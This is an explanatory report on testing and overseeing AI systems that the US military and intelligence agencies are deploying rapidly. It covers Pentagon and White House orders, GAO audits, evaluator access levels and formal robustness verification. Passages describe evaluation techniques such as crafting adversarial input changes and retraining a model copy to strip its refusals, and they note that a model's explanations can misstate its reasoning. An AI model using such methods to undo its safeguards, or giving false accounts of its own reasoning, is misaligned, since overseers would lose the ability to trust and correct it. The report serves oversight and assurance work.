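# Verifying and validating AI systems before accelerated deployment in national security

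## What is being deployed, how military systems were tested before, and the orders to go faster

Organisations verify and validate a system before they rely on it. Verification checks that the system meets its written requirements. Validation checks that it does the job its users need, in the conditions where they need it. A radio that transmits at the power specified in the contract can pass verification but fail validation because soldiers wearing gloves cannot turn the dial. US government agencies usually group both under the term test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV).

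The US armed forces developed their testing practices for aircraft, missiles and other equipment that took years to develop and then changed slowly. Since January 2026, the Pentagon's leadership has wanted the newest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. Private companies build these models, keep many of the details private, and release new versions every few months. Defence and intelligence organisations have to work out how much they need to know about such a system before people depend on it, and how much they can find out in the time available.

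### Models, agents and systems

An AI model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. In training, a computer repeatedly adjusts those values until the function's outputs match a set of examples or receive good ratings. The finished values, called weights, determine what the model does. Anyone who has the weights can copy the model, run it and alter it. But nobody can yet predict what a large model will do by examining its weights, the way an engineer can predict what a circuit will do by tracing its diagram.

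Some models are narrow, meaning they do one task. The best-known military case is Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017. Intelligence analysts were then spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies, according to the *Written Statement for the Record* that Cameron Stanley (2026) gave to a House subcommittee. Stanley heads the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the Pentagon's adoption of AI. Maven's engineers trained models to scan the video and alert an analyst when an object of interest appeared. Such a detector is fairly easy to score, because a tester with labelled pictures knows whether each one contains a truck and can count the misses and false alarms.

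Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok are products built on them. A user types a request and the model produces text, software code or images. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes these outputs as convincing but not always correct. The same model can fill in travel forms, summarise a policy and write a program. Nobody can draw up a complete set of right answers for a model because its tasks can't all be listed in advance.

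An AI agent is a model that software connects to tools and runs in a loop. A person gives the model a goal. The model picks an action, such as searching a database or sending a message, and the software carries it out and returns the result. The model then picks the next action. An agent's mistake may change a file before anyone sees it, whereas a chatbot's mistake is only text on a screen until somebody acts on it.

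A military unit receives a fielded system, which consists of one or more models together with the data feeds, standing instructions, interface, network and people who work with them. Palantir's Maven Smart System, for example, combines intelligence and other data streams for commanders and speeds up the choice of targets. The same model weights may perform well in one system and badly in another, so a good score for a model does not carry over to the system around it. Stanley made much the same point to the subcommittee about Maven's early years, when good detection models supplied results to analysts who were moving between eight disconnected screens.

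### The scale of use in 2026

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its portal for commercial AI models, in December 2025. Gemini was the first product, and the intended users were about three million service members, civilians and contractors. By 14 May 2026, according to Stanley, the portal had more than 1.2 million users and over 60,000 deployed agents. The department had trained some 30,000 people to use it, or about one user in forty.

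The numbers have grown since, but officials' counts differ. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, reported that James Mazol, the deputy under secretary for research and engineering, put the total at 1.7 million users in September and said that about half a million of them used generative AI almost every day. The same week, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher figure, also from a senior official. An official had already put the number of agents at 100,000 in April, three weeks before Stanley told Congress it was 60,000. Perhaps one official was counting agents that staff had created and the other was counting agents in service. Mazol also said that the department would put frontier models on its secret and top secret networks and into its most restricted programmes.

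Maven is the smaller platform, but its use has heavier consequences. Stanley credited it and a companion data platform with enabling US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began at the end of February 2026. In September he said the strikes took place over 38 days, which is about 340 targets a day. At the same conference, covered in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), Mazol said Maven had grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 by September. In his written statement, Stanley describes targeting timelines shrinking "from days into seconds" in one passage and from weeks to hours in another, perhaps referring to different parts of the process.

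Stanley concluded from this record that the open question was no longer whether AI-enabled warfare works but how to scale it. The figures do not support so strong a conclusion, because they measure only volume and speed. His statement contains no numbers on how many of the 13,000 were the right targets, or on how many of those the commanders would have found without Maven.

### The older testing sequence

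Testing a traditional weapon starts with a written requirement. The programme office turns it into a test and evaluation master plan, which sets minimum and desired levels of performance, the criteria for judging them and the points at which someone must decide whether to continue. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), part of a study that the Department of the Air Force (DAF) requested, describes the steps that follow.

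Developmental testing comes first. The builder and the programme office test components, then subsystems, then hardware and software together, to verify that the product meets its technical specifications and the contract. For an aircraft, engineers establish at this stage that it is safe to fly. If the product fails, it goes back to the designers.

Operational testing comes next. Federal law, as published on GovInfo, defines it as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" of whether equipment is effective and suitable for use by "typical military users". In an aircraft test, for example, ordinary pilots fly in whatever weather occurs. A system that fails returns to developmental testing.

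Any system that runs on a government network also needs an authorization to operate (ATO). An official reviews the evidence about the system's security and signs the authorization if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. The decision covers the risk to the network and its data, but does not establish that the system performs its task well.

Fielding begins only after that, and it happens in stages. Initial operating capability means that a regular unit can use the system effectively. Full operational capability, when the system has performed all its missions in its various environments, may come several years later.

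This sequence rested on three assumptions that held well enough for aircraft. The first was that the product was fixed. Under the statute on operational testing, which PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces* reproduces, an official determines how many articles of a new system the government will buy for testing. That makes sense when the articles come off one production line and testing ten of them gives a fair idea of how the thousandth will perform. The second assumption was that the owner held the design, so that when a test went wrong, someone could open up the system, find the fault and change it. The third was that the task was known, because a tester needs to know what an air-to-air missile is for before deciding what counts as a miss.

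None of these holds for a commercial frontier model. The company may change the model at any time and owns its weights and training data, and users are still discovering what to do with it.

### The case for a different kind of testing

The view that AI needs its own kind of testing predates GenAI.mil. In March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created, concluded that traditional testing was an inefficient way to gain justified confidence in AI and that "an entirely new type of T&E will be needed". It urged the services to test continuously, from writing requirements through maintenance, and to monitor systems while they run.

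Two years later the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) endorsed that advice and explained why. A model in use is certain to meet conditions absent from its training data, and it will sometimes behave in ways that nobody expected. Engineers then retrain it on the new data. But the retrained model is a different product from the one that passed the test, so testers have to test it again under both the old conditions and the new ones. After a few rounds of this, developmental testing can no longer be distinguished from operational testing. Models are also probabilistic, so passing a test once proves little, and adversaries can attack them through their inputs.

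The Pentagon's Office of Developmental Test, Evaluation and Assessment gives a further reason in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*. If an aircraft flies well at 300 knots and at 400, aerodynamic theory lets an engineer infer how it will fly at 350. Machine learning has no comparable theory, and a small change in the input can produce an erratic change in the output. Testers therefore cannot safely infer results between test points, and there are far too many possible inputs to try them all. The office wants testing to continue after fielding. It had guidebooks on the subject but no formally approved policy.

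The Academies' committee said that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI. The few examples the committee knew of, including Maven, had been added to existing systems after those systems were fielded, outside the normal acquisition process. The committee's proposed remedy assumed that the Air Force would record data from its own sensors, send the data home and retrain its own models. But the company that develops a frontier model retrains it on its own schedule and for all its customers. Frontier models need repeated testing at least as much, and the government has less to work with.

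These critics wanted more testing, spread over a system's whole life, and "much greater investments" to pay for it. They agreed with the Pentagon's present leaders that the old sequence did not suit AI, but they did not conclude that testing was an obstacle. The Academies saw Project Maven as showing the importance of rigorous testing, while Stanley saw it as a model for fielding technology faster than formal programmes allow.

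### The January 2026 memo

On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the department, which released it three days later. (President Trump rebranded the Defense Department as the Department of War by executive order in 2025, but a formal change of name would need an act of Congress.) The strategy aims to create an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). Each of its seven "pace-setting projects" is to have a single accountable leader, report progress monthly and give users a first demonstration within six months. One project is GenAI.mil, and another, Agent Network, concerns agents for managing battles and supporting decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it).

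The most important passage for testing covers what Hegseth called model parity. He directed the CDAO to arrange a delivery schedule with vendors that lets the department deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and he made this a primary criterion for future model purchases. The order applies to updates as well as first purchases, so a new 30-day period begins with each model release.

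In a second passage, on "blockers", Hegseth listed data sharing, ATOs, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring among the things that hinder rapid fielding, and told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. A monthly Barrier Removal Board, overseen by the under secretary for research and engineering, can waive any non-statutory requirement and escalate other obstacles for immediate resolution. The CDAO is also to push for ATO reciprocity, under which one office accepts another's authorization without repeating the review. According to Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said in a speech that month that the department now treated such barriers as operational risks and was "blowing up these barriers".

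The board can waive test requirements set by the department's own directives and instructions, but not the operational tests that federal law requires for major weapons programmes. A subscription to a commercial chatbot does not obviously count as a major weapons programme, so the board can probably waive most of the testing rules for the models on GenAI.mil.

Hegseth justified the faster pace by saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. He gave no estimate of either risk. The measures he ordered track deployment speed, operational cycle length, usage and mission effect, along with a benchmark for the "objectivity" of a model's answers. The unclassified text contains no measure of how often a system fails.

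Deployment has been slower than the order calls for. Hegseth announced in January that Grok would go live on GenAI.mil later that month. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that Grok arrived on 31 August, the same day as ChatGPT, which the Pentagon added only after months of security testing. Anthropic's Claude, also on the original list, stayed off because of a dispute over the company's limits on military use. Bringing in a new vendor probably takes longer than updating a model from a vendor already on the network, so these delays do not show that 30 days is impossible. Both products had cleared Impact Level 5, the department's highest authorization for cloud services that hold sensitive but unclassified data. Like an ATO, this authorization is a judgement about security, so a model can receive it and still give wrong answers.

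### NSPM-11

On 5 June 2026, five months after the memo, President Trump extended the push for speed to the intelligence agencies and every other body with a national security role. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced National Security Memorandum 25, which the Biden administration had issued in October 2024. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first.

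The policy has four pillars. Adoption means making the most advanced frontier models broadly available to national security staff "without delay". Adaptation means taking commercial or open-source technology from a range of suppliers and fitting it to its intended use. Assurance means that agencies must ensure every AI technology they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and must apply "rigorous security and functionality measures", including TEVV. Accountability means that commanders and agency heads remain responsible for lawful use and for civil liberties.

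Trump's memorandum defines the four properties in the assurance pillar. The table gives the definitions in slightly simpler words, with an invented example of a system that summarises intercepted messages for an analyst.

| Property | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | On ordinary messages, the summary never omits a named person |
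| Robustness | The system keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended conditions | The summary stays accurate when the transcript is garbled or full of slang |
| Steerability | People can shape the system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives | Developers can train the model to report evidence against the analyst's theory, and it does |
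| Controllability | People can monitor the system's operation and results and take corrective action | A supervisor notices bad summaries and withdraws the system that day |

None of the definitions includes a threshold. "As required" means somebody still has to write the requirement, which is the hard part for a general-purpose model. Steerability is close to what Hegseth meant by alignment, so the two orders are in tension. In January he accepted that alignment would be imperfect, but in June Trump required agencies to ensure steerability.

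The assurance pillar also addresses the fixed-product problem. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable a system US forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. If agencies can enforce this, the government will at least know if the model in use differs materially from the one that was tested.

Most of the specific testing duties are orders to write methods. The Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), had 120 days to submit standardised TEVV methodologies for review by two White House offices. A joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance, with baseline security practices, had the same deadline. Within 90 days, officials had to draw up a plan for computing resources that included a test range for national security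 uses of AI, if Congress provided the money. Trump also ordered the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to be updated within 90 days.

Agencies had the same 120 days to revise their procurement rules to bring in new models quickly, so the rules for faster buying and the methods for checking the models were both due on 3 October 2026, almost nine months after the 30-day target was set. Trump did not name a test that models must pass before deployment, or an official who can hold one back.

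### The bodies that test and oversee

In August 2025 the deputy secretary moved the CDAO under the under secretary for research and engineering to speed up the adoption of AI (CDAO, 2025). The same under secretary oversees the Barrier Removal Board and the office for developmental testing, so one official is responsible for fielding AI quickly, for waiving the rules that slow it down and for the department's policy on developmental tests. In November 2026 the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, after the president ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence". Vincent (2026) pointed out in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new term changes no existing regulation and marks no technical milestone. Vincent also found that the office's redesigned website lists only its two most senior officials, and the Pentagon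 would not confirm who runs the Maven programme.

The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is the most independent of the Pentagon's testers. The President appoints the director, a civilian, with the Senate's consent, and must give both houses of Congress the reasons for any removal. The office judges operational tests of major weapons programmes, although Hegseth cut its staff heavily in 2025. How much AI the office oversees depends partly on which AI systems become formal programmes. Maven may soon become one, because in March 2026 the deputy secretary ordered its conversion into a program of record, with its own place in the budget, by the end of the fiscal year.

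The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, runs an AI Security Center. Under NSPM-11, the center is a channel for partnerships with willing AI companies. These partnerships may include sharing intelligence about threats, vetting staff and running joint red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker. Trump singled out malicious distillation as a threat, in which an adversary trains a copy of a model on the original's answers.

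The civilian counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The center tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with the companies that make them, so it has experience with the products the Pentagon is buying. But Trump did not address NSPM-11 to the Secretary of Commerce, and its unclassified text gives neither NIST nor the center a role in writing the new test methods.

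## Visibility: what an organisation can see of an AI system it depends on

Visibility is what an organisation can find out about an AI system it depends on: whether it exists, where it came from, how it has changed, how it behaves, how it is used and with what results. All testing requires some visibility, because testers cannot examine a system that nobody has told them about. If the vendor replaces a model in June, testers can learn little about the new one from a test they ran in May.

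Information about an AI system is spread across several parties. In a product like the Maven Smart System, a developer trains the model and an integrator (Palantir, in Maven's case) combines it with data feeds and screens. A cloud host runs the computers, an agency buys the product and authorises it for the network, and military units use it. The table lists six questions about visibility and the party most likely to know each answer.

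| Question | Who usually holds the answer | Why it may not reach the people who need it |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI systems do we have? | Each unit and buying office, for its own systems | Secret programmes stay off shared lists; vendors add AI to older software; staff use tools without approval |
| What are they made of? | The developer, for training data and methods; the integrator, for everything around the model | Trade secrecy; contracts that never asked |
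| What has changed? | Developer, integrator and cloud host, each for its own part | No duty to give notice |
| How do they behave? | The developer, from its own tests; the agency, if it tests | Unpublished results; too few qualified testers |
| How are our people using them? | Whoever keeps the logs | Missing logs; classification; nobody assigned to read them |
| What came of it? | The units that acted on the output | Nobody matches the outcome to the output behind it |

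An organisation needs separate records of an AI system's use and its results. Suppose an analyst asks for a summary of an intercepted message at 09:14 and accepts it. The usage log records both events. Two weeks later, a colleague rereads the original and notices that the summary left out a name, but mentions the error only in an email or doesn't record it at all. The agency can work out how often its summaries go wrong in practice only if someone combines the two records.

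Changes are also hard to track because a system can change while its model stays the same. An integrator who rewrites the standing instructions sent with every request may alter thousands of answers without changing the model's weights. NSPM-11 requires the government's approval for material changes, but someone still has to decide whether a small edit to the instructions is material.

### Transparency, explainability and interpretability

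Writers on AI often use "transparency" as if it meant the same as visibility, but transparency concerns what the holder of information discloses. A developer that publishes a hundred pages about its model is transparent, but an agency gains visibility from those pages only if somebody there reads them and they describe the version the agency runs. An agency can also learn much about a secretive company's model by testing it.

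Explainability is the ability of a system, or of a tool attached to it, to give a person an understandable reason for a particular output. That reason may be false. If a user asks a language model why it flagged a message, the model generates a plausible explanation the same way it generates any other text, and the explanation may not match the computation that produced the flag.

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can work out, from a model's internal numbers, how it arrives at its outputs. Researchers have made some progress in interpreting large models, but an organisation can have good visibility of a model without being able to interpret it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades, knowing its effects and side effects fairly well, before anyone knew how it worked.

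### What an evaluator can establish with different kinds of access

An outsider can study a model's behaviour directly, but what they can find depends on how much of the model the developer lets them access.

With query-only access, often called black-box access, the evaluator can only send in messages and read the summaries. The evaluator can count omissions in summaries of a thousand messages whose contents are known, try slang and garbled transcripts, and look for inputs that break the system. These tests can prove that the system has a fault but not that it has none, and they give the evaluator little information to explain the faults they reveal. If the vendor also filters inputs and outputs, the evaluator is testing the model and the filter together and may not be able to tell which one produced a refusal.

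Partial internal access, or grey-box access, also shows an evaluator some of what happens between input and output. The developer might share the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, share the model's unedited working notes, or let the evaluator train a copy of the model further. Two summaries can name the same man in equally confident wording even though the model assigned his name a probability of 99% in one and 51% in the other. An evaluator who sees the probabilities can send the second summary to a human for checking. Further training lets the evaluator test how much new data it takes to undo a behaviour that the developer trained in.

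Full access to the weights, or white-box access, lets the evaluator run a frozen copy on a secure government computer and feed it real classified messages. Searching for failures also takes much less guesswork, because the evaluator can calculate how strongly each part of a message affects the summary and use that to build the small alterations most likely to spoil the summary. The evaluator can retrain a copy to stop refusing requests and find out which abilities the refusals were hiding. Researchers can also record the model's internal activity while it works. But inspecting the weights does not show what data the model was trained on.

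An evaluator needs documents: descriptions of the training data and methods, the developer's own test results, and its incident records. These can settle matters that testing alone often cannot. If the questions in a test were also in the training data, a high score may show only that the model remembered the answers. If the developer already knows that the model drops names from transcripts in one language, its documents can spare the agency from having to discover this itself. An evaluator may have such documents with any level of access to the model, including none. The documents are only as good as the developer's candour and record-keeping, so an evaluator who also has the model's weights is much better off, because they can use the weights to check some of the developer's statements.

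Developers have a fair reason to limit who receives a model's weights. The weights are the product, and if one careless recipient leaks them, the leak can't be reversed. An evaluator could run most of the same tests at less risk on the developer's premises or on a sealed machine.

### Two hard cases

An agency that holds a model's weights and runs the model on its own machines has a good deal of visibility, even if it has no idea how the weights produce the answers. It knows that the system exists, controls every change, and can test the model's behaviour as often as it likes. It probably knows little about the training data, and it knows how its staff use the model only if it keeps logs. Its inability to explain the model's answers matters mainly in situations that its testers have not tried.

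A second agency has logs of every request and response, but its vendor gives its evaluators no access to the model. This agency may know more than the first about how the system is used, but it can see the system's behaviour only on the questions people happened to ask. It cannot find out how the summariser would handle a dialect that has not come up yet. If the vendor swaps the model, the agency might notice a change in the answers, but only after analysts have relied on some of them.

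These cases also show that "can find out" in the definition could mean either having permission to look or being able to. Ability is the better test, so an organisation has visibility of a fact if its own people, or evaluators working for it, could establish that fact in time to act on it. An agency that holds the weights but employs nobody who can run a test has permission to look but little ability to find anything out. A shortage of staff therefore reduces visibility, just as a trade secret does.

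### Counting the Pentagon's systems

For years, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has been asking the Pentagon for a full list of its AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found that the department had begun an inventory but had left out classified activities and had no overall plan for completing it. The department later supplied a plan, and GAO closed its recommendation to produce one.

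GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, reports 378 Pentagon AI use cases as of February 2026. A use case is a specific scenario in which someone employs AI. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reported that CDAO officials told the auditors they were still seeking information and that the true total was probably higher. GAO had earlier found that 20 federal agencies together reported about 1,200 current and planned uses. Agencies may define a "use" differently, so the totals do not show that the Pentagon uses less AI. Civilian agencies publish their inventories online, whereas GAO's auditors had to consult a classified list to choose Pentagon cases for another review.

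A list of use cases also gives little information about agents. GenAI.mil alone has tens of thousands of agents, so nearly all of them must share an entry with others or have none. Nobody could use the list to find out which agents can send messages or change files.

An organisation can also acquire AI it did not ask for. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes how the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, acquired software for tracking building maintenance, to which the vendor added a chatbot. The agency had not written a requirement for a chatbot, so it had no specification to verify it against. An official listing the agency's AI purchases could also easily have overlooked the maintenance software.

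Unapproved use is harder still to count. An officer who pastes a paragraph into a public chatbot on a personal phone leaves no contract, licence or government log. Network monitoring can catch this on a work computer, but an inventory based on what offices say they have bought will miss both cases. Advocates of faster deployment can reasonably argue that staff who have a good approved tool have less reason to use a hidden one, and that the agency can log what they do with the approved tool. GenAI.mil has probably made some use visible in this way, but the Pentagon would need figures on unapproved use from before and after the launch to show how much.

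### What the contracts leave out

A buyer has the most leverage over a vendor before signing a contract. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), GAO asked 13 private companies how they buy AI, and some stressed negotiating intellectual property and data rights. The Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on the subject. It agreed to write some and planned to publish an instruction by September 2024, but GAO still lists its recommendation for this guidance as open, along with three others that depend on it. The DoD Inspector General also found that the department's AI policy and its plan for carrying out its 2023 AI strategy were overdue.

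GAO's 2026 review of 13 acquisitions at four agencies, including the Pentagon, gives examples of what happens without good contract terms. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) needed a tool to help local communities plan for natural disasters. A new contract would have taken too long, so they placed an order under an existing one, but its terms did not allow them to require the vendor to test the tool after the award. In another FEMA purchase, of software that assesses disaster damage, officials had not obtained the right to share the model's outputs with state and federal partners. Both cases are civilian, but a defence office under orders to deploy within 30 days has the same reason to use an existing contract.

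Maven's officials took more care, holding a two-day meeting of lawyers, programme staff and contracting officers to work out which rights the government needed. Afterwards, they still wanted more training on the contract clauses.

Most of the contracts that GAO reviewed were for services, in which the vendor keeps the model and supplies its outputs. The auditors thought this was often the better way to buy AI, because a model needs continuing attention and a service contract can pay for it. But a customer who buys only outputs has only black-box access to the model unless the contract provides for more. The Pentagon has also used agreements that fall outside the normal procurement rules, including four with leading AI companies in July 2025 worth up to $200 million each. These agreements can attract firms that avoid government work, but GAO has warned that they could reduce accountability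 and transparency.

Good terms are of little use if nobody in the office can apply them. Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed on this point, including the Pentagon, had trouble getting access to experts such as data scientists. Staff at the Department of Veterans Affairs struggled even to write the criteria for choosing between vendors. The Pentagon also does not know exactly who is in its AI workforce. In a separate review, GAO recommended that it set a timeline for fully defining and identifying that workforce. The department partially agreed and said it would need more money.

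### The October 2026 study

The GAO study of October 2026 is the fullest public account of what Pentagon offices know about their own AI. It examines "Responsible AI", the department's name for its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The deputy secretary set out six tenets for this approach in a 2021 memo, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 lines of effort. The tenets mainly stress department-wide oversight, verification, real-time monitoring and cooperation with allies, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Alissa Czyz, who directed the study, told NPR that the memo showed what the department wanted done but lacked the force of a formal instruction.

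The auditors surveyed ten components: the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force, National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, Defense Intelligence Agency, Cyber Command, Special Operations Command and Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Each answered questions about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

The answers on governance were fairly good. Every component had taken at least one step to oversee its project. Nine had set up or begun to set up oversight bodies in their guidance, and seven had done the same for oversight activities.

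The answers about particular systems were weaker. Four of the ten respondents said that the requirements for their project did not align with the Responsible AI tenets. Testers verify a system against its requirements, so they may never test a property that appears only in a policy memo. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, while the other seven said that someone would. Six had identified risks in operational use. The other four may have safe systems or may not have looked very hard, so the six are not necessarily the worse group.

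Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the Air Force complained that its industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. A Marine Corps respondent said that the department's Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. If that is generally true, the tools for assessing AI are missing from the networks where some of its most consequential uses take place.

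The department's Responsible AI Working Council, where components are supposed to share such problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials attributed this to competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four components told GAO that they had difficulties in those months that collaboration would have helped with. The Air Force, for instance, was designing its own governance structure and had trouble finding out what others did. The council is meeting again, but it still has no charter that defines roles or how often it meets.

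The CDAO's Responsible AI Division had authority to fill ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist, and by February 2026 it had filled three. Officials thought the division was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The components do most of the work on the 378 use cases themselves, but these three people were the central source of advice, and respondents had asked for more access to expertise. By April 2026, four years after the department drew up its 64 lines of effort, 29 were unfinished.

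GAO recommended writing a charter for the council and addressing the division's staffing. A GAO representative told NPR that the Pentagon had agreed with both recommendations by email but had carried out neither by 22 October. Doing so may take years, judging by an earlier recommendation. In March 2022, GAO asked the department to define who is responsible for what when its components collaborate on AI, and officials now expect to finish by April 2027.

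GAO cautioned that the ten projects cannot represent all 378. Czyz added that some were at an early stage, when a respondent might reasonably not know the monitoring arrangements. According to EconoTimes, the survey ran from June to August 2025. GAO updated its case summaries to March 2026, but the answers came in before Hegseth's January strategy. The offices were therefore not yet under orders to deploy models within 30 days, and they already had trouble answering basic questions about their systems. The strategy may since have led some offices to tidy up their lists and plans, but none of its published measures concerns monitoring.

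### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, is concerned with people who lack even the access GAO's auditors had. In an essay for Just Security, she describes national security decision-making as a black box because classification hides it from the public and makes it hard for Congress and the courts to oversee. An AI model is also a black box, because its users cannot follow how it reached a recommendation. When officials use AI to make national security decisions, they work within what she calls a double black box, where even they cannot fully understand the decisions that are hidden from outsiders.

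Deeks argues that the two kinds of opacity make each other worse. Overseers of secret activities already struggle to discover unlawful acts, and now they must also work out whether the use of a particular tool complied with the law. To judge whether a policy was wise, they need to know how good the model's predictions were. If something goes wrong, they have to divide the blame between an official and an algorithm. The executive could already decline to justify a decision because its reasons were secret, and now it may not have a full account of those reasons to give. Deeks argues that people who work in secret, even in good faith, are as prone to carelessness and groupthink as anyone else and have fewer outsiders to correct them.

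A programmer with the weights can inspect every number in a model's calculation and has difficulty only in interpreting them, so Deeks's claim that even programmers generally cannot access a model's internal processes needs adjusting. Testers with the access described above can therefore learn a lot about the inner box from outside. Trade secrecy is a separate barrier with commercial models. The Air Force's complaint about proprietary models concerned information that developers have, at least in part, but do not share. Contracts can help with this secrecy, but they cannot make a neural network intelligible.

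Her remedies mostly address the outer box. Congress could pass a law on high-risk national security AI modelled on the one for covert action, require reports on its use, or create a joint committee on AI with permanent expert staff. The executive could set up an interagency review of its riskiest tools and involve its lawyers before an agency adopts one. These measures would help, but GAO's survey suggests that even a committee with every clearance could learn only what people inside an agency have found out. GAO's auditors got past the secrecy, and three of the ten people they asked did not know whether anyone would monitor their system.

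Deeks also hopes for help from less usual sources, including foreign allies and technology companies, which have expertise and access that the government needs. A company can act as a check only if it knows how the government uses its product.

### What the developer cannot see

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Bloomberg that he did not know what role, if any, his company's model Claude had played in a missile strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, noted that the Pentagon's targeting platform was running Claude at the time. Amodei also said that the use did not violate Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. He could say that from knowing how the system is meant to work, but he would need government records to find out whether a person weighed the evidence that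 day and whether any of it came from Claude.

His ignorance is to be expected, given how these systems run. When an ordinary customer sends Claude a request over the internet, it passes through computers that Anthropic or its partners operate, and the company can look for misuse and faults. On a classified network, requests and answers stay on that network. Most of the developer's staff lack the clearance to read them, and those with clearance still need a reason to see a particular operation. The military has good reason for these restrictions, since a log of questions about targets would be valuable to any foreign intelligence service.

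Under this arrangement, the government cannot fully examine the model it uses, and the developer, which can examine the model, cannot follow how the government uses it. The developer therefore has no independent way to enforce limits on use. The Pentagon may not mind, since Hegseth's strategy asks for models free of usage policies that would limit lawful military applications. But the developer also loses the failure reports it relies on to improve the model. If Claude misread place names in a certain kind of intercepted message, Anthropic might learn of it only when someone with clearance sent it an unclassified description of the fault, and until then the same fault could pass into the next version.

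## Verification: checking a system against a written requirement

To verify a system, a tester gathers evidence on whether a particular version of it meets a written requirement, such as "the summariser answers within ten seconds for any message of up to 5,000 words". The evidence may come from inspecting the design, running tests or, for some systems, a mathematical proof. The finding applies only to that version, that requirement and the conditions named in it, so the tester has to check again if any of them changes.

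A summariser required to answer within ten seconds meets that requirement if it answers in nine, even if it leaves out half the names. Discovering that analysts need the names is part of validation.

Arms control negotiators use "verification" to mean one state confirming what another state has. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* gives the example of two Soviet missiles with identical first stages, the SS-20 and the SS-25. Of the two, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors told them apart by their neutron signatures. A model's weights and code give off no such signal, so a state could not easily confirm that a rival's targeting model stays within an agreed limit. An agency verifying its own system is better placed because it can at least run the system and observe its behavior.

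### Why learned systems are hard to verify

In conventional software, programmers turn each requirement into lines of code, and a reviewer can trace the requirement to those lines and back. A trained model has no lines of code that correspond to a requirement. Engineers who build a truck detector supply thousands of labelled pictures in place of the requirement, because nobody knows how to write down which arrangements of pixel values count as a truck.

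A tester can still check the detector on pictures that the engineers kept back from training. If it agrees with the labels on 95% of them, the tester has verified that it reaches 95% on similar pictures. If none of the pictures showed trucks under snow, the score is a poor guide to how well the detector finds them. Any mistakes in the labels also count as correct answers in the test.

Requirements for general-purpose models are often even vaguer. Two careful testers could disagree about whether a given answer meets the requirement "Give the commander an accurate summary." They have to replace it with a narrower requirement that they can check, and the value of the verification then depends on how close that requirement is to what was originally wanted.

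### Proving a property over a range of inputs

A test covers one input at a time. In formal verification, a program called a verifier tries to prove that a network meets a requirement for every input in a range, even though the range holds infinitely many. In the definition that *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives, the verifier receives a network Φ, a set X of inputs and a set S of unsafe outputs, and tries to show that

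Φ(x) ∉ S for every x in X.

A common choice of requirement is local robustness. Start with an input x, such as a photograph that the network labels as a truck, and pick a small distance ε. The network is locally robust at x if it gives the same answer for every input within distance ε of x. Distance usually means the largest change to any single value, so every pixel in the photograph may become lighter or darker by up to ε:

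answer(x′) = answer(x) for every x′ with max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε.

This requirement is appealing because nobody has to define a truck to write it. But it only requires the network's labels to be consistent, so a network that labels every picture "truck" meets it.

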